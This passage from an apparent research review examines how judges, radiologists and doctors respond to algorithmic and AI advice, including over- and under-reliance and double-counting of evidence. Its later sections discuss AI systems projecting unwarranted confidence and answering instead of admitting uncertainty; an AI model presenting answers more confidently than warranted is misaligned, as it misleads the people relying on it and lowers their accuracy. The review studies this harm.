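People may follow a recommendation even when they think it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, explain this with a model in which the decision-maker uses the recommendation as a reference point for judging the outcome. If she goes against it and turns out to be wrong, she suffers a loss beyond the harm done by the mistake. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against a computer's advice may face a backlash that she would have escaped if the computer had agreed with her.

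Let *a* be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *b* the cost of releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. Without a recommendation, the judge should release a defendant if the risk of a crime is no higher than

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the computer recommends jail and the judge would suffer an extra loss *d* for wrongly overruling it, the highest risk she will accept falls to

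*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, she should release anyone whose risk is 25% or lower. But if *d* is 2, she will release only those whose risk is below about 17%. She will then jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 20% after considering all the computer's information. She will do so because of the recommendation, even though it didn't persuade her that he was dangerous.

Honest confidence figures wouldn't fully solve this problem, because they would correct the judge's beliefs but leave the extra loss in place. Projected confidence may also increase *d* by making a recommendation harder to justify ignoring, though this is an inference, since the model treats *d* as given. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding the recommendation can help when the software's prediction is uncertain. The judge loses some information, but she can then act freely on what only she has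 seen, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

A natural experiment with American bail judges supports the model. The judges had the same computer predictions of risk throughout, but from June 2011 cases with low or moderate scores also came with an explicit recommendation to be lenient. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that these recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is rare evidence from real decisions that presentation alone can change what professionals do. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed the consequences for judges of certain decisions, since a judge can point to it if a lenient decision goes wrong. The increase doesn't show whether the decisions got better or worse.

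Elections seem to make judges more afraid of visible mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. The software presumably hadn't become more accurate in that period, so fear is a better explanation than new trust in its predictions. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

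### Advice that people doubt or reject

AI advice can also make people less sure of themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. Each participant chatted briefly with another player, predicted how much money the other would give them and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an "AI" estimate, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's. Their confidence fell, and it fell more among those who rejected the estimate.

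This seems to contradict the film experiments, in which confidence more than doubled without payment. The most likely reason is that the 440 participants had already committed to an answer before the AI disagreed, while many people facing the film questions had no earlier answer to defend. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes another experiment without a prior commitment, in which some of 300 people were randomly given AI advice on planning events. The advice raised their confidence in both themselves and the AI, although the researchers had removed a key step from it and people who relied on it tended to miss the omission. The experiment with conflicting advice also had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from asking people to reconsider.

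Professionals often give good advice too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's probabilities for various diseases. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing its probabilities didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

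The radiologists moved towards the AI's figures but not far enough. They also treated those figures as independent evidence, although they and the AI had used the same X-ray. Suppose half the patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. A radiologist sees the shadow, and the AI detects it too and reports 75%. If she counts that report as new evidence, she triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, and ends up 90% sure when she should have stayed at 75%.

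Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the AI's advice would only reduce its benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make the advice harmful. In the experiment, assistance improved radiologists' diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, even though it stated its uncertainty openly. The researchers conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

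An early test of chatbots also found that doctors gained little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. These doctors scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself.

Experts may be especially prone to rejecting help. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of decisions, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. A correct suggestion led them to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one in only 8.3%. Non-experts were significantly more likely than experts to make this correction.

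Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, reports that people fell furthest short of making the best use of advice when the adviser was very good, and that telling them how good the adviser was didn't solve the problem.

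Relying too little on AI does more harm as AI improves. A Microsoft study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, had the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

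If the AI's errors on the very hard cases were unrelated to the physicians', then in 100 such cases the AI would be right and the physician wrong about 53 times, and the reverse would happen about six times. A physician who always ignored the AI would get those six right but miss the 53. One who followed it in a random half of the cases would get about 60 of the 100 right, still 23 fewer than the AI alone. The study compared the AI with physicians but didn't test how they would use its advice, so it can't show how often they would have accepted its diagnoses or caught its mistakes. These cases were also unusually hard, and a warning that made doctors more sceptical would lead to fewer missed diagnoses in routine work where they already do well.

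### How much of the harm comes from projected confidence

Nobody appears to have compared all three groups needed to measure the distortion: people given no advice, people given confident wrong advice, and people given the same advice presented honestly. The film experiments could provide most of this comparison with little extra work by adding a group in which the AI's advice is presented as uncertain. For now, any estimate has to combine studies that aren't fully comparable.

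The experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues comes closest to measuring how far confident AI advice distorts human decisions. Unhedged AI answers lowered accuracy by 10.3 percentage points compared with having no AI. First-person hedges recovered 8.9 of those points (86%) and impersonal hedges recovered 4.0 (39%), though the smaller gain could be due to chance. These percentages probably overstate how much honesty would help, because half of the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong.

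The two trials of AI-trained doctors suggest that warnings recover about half of the loss caused by planted errors. The errors lowered scores by 14.0 points in the 2025 trial, and the warnings raised them by 7.6 points in the 2026 trial. The comparison is rough because the trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The confidence interval for the recovery is also wide, running from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it. Some of the recovery came from the second opinion included in the warnings.

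Other results suggest a much smaller share. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, hedges that matched the model's internal confidence didn't improve people's own answers. Showing probabilities didn't help on the LSAT questions either. The difference may depend on whether people who doubt the AI can find a better answer, as participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could by searching the internet.

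These results suggest that projected confidence causes perhaps a quarter of the harm from wrong advice, and probably no more than half. Its share is likely higher where people can easily check the advice and lower where they can't. The rest of the harm comes from people having a wrong answer to follow, however the system presents it.

Incentives to appear confident may also explain some of that remainder, because they affect whether an AI answers at all. Comparing two presentations of the same advice does not measure this effect. If Step 3.5 Flash had replied "I don't know" to the film questions, participants would have had no wrong answers to copy and would probably have avoided most of the 18-point fall in accuracy.
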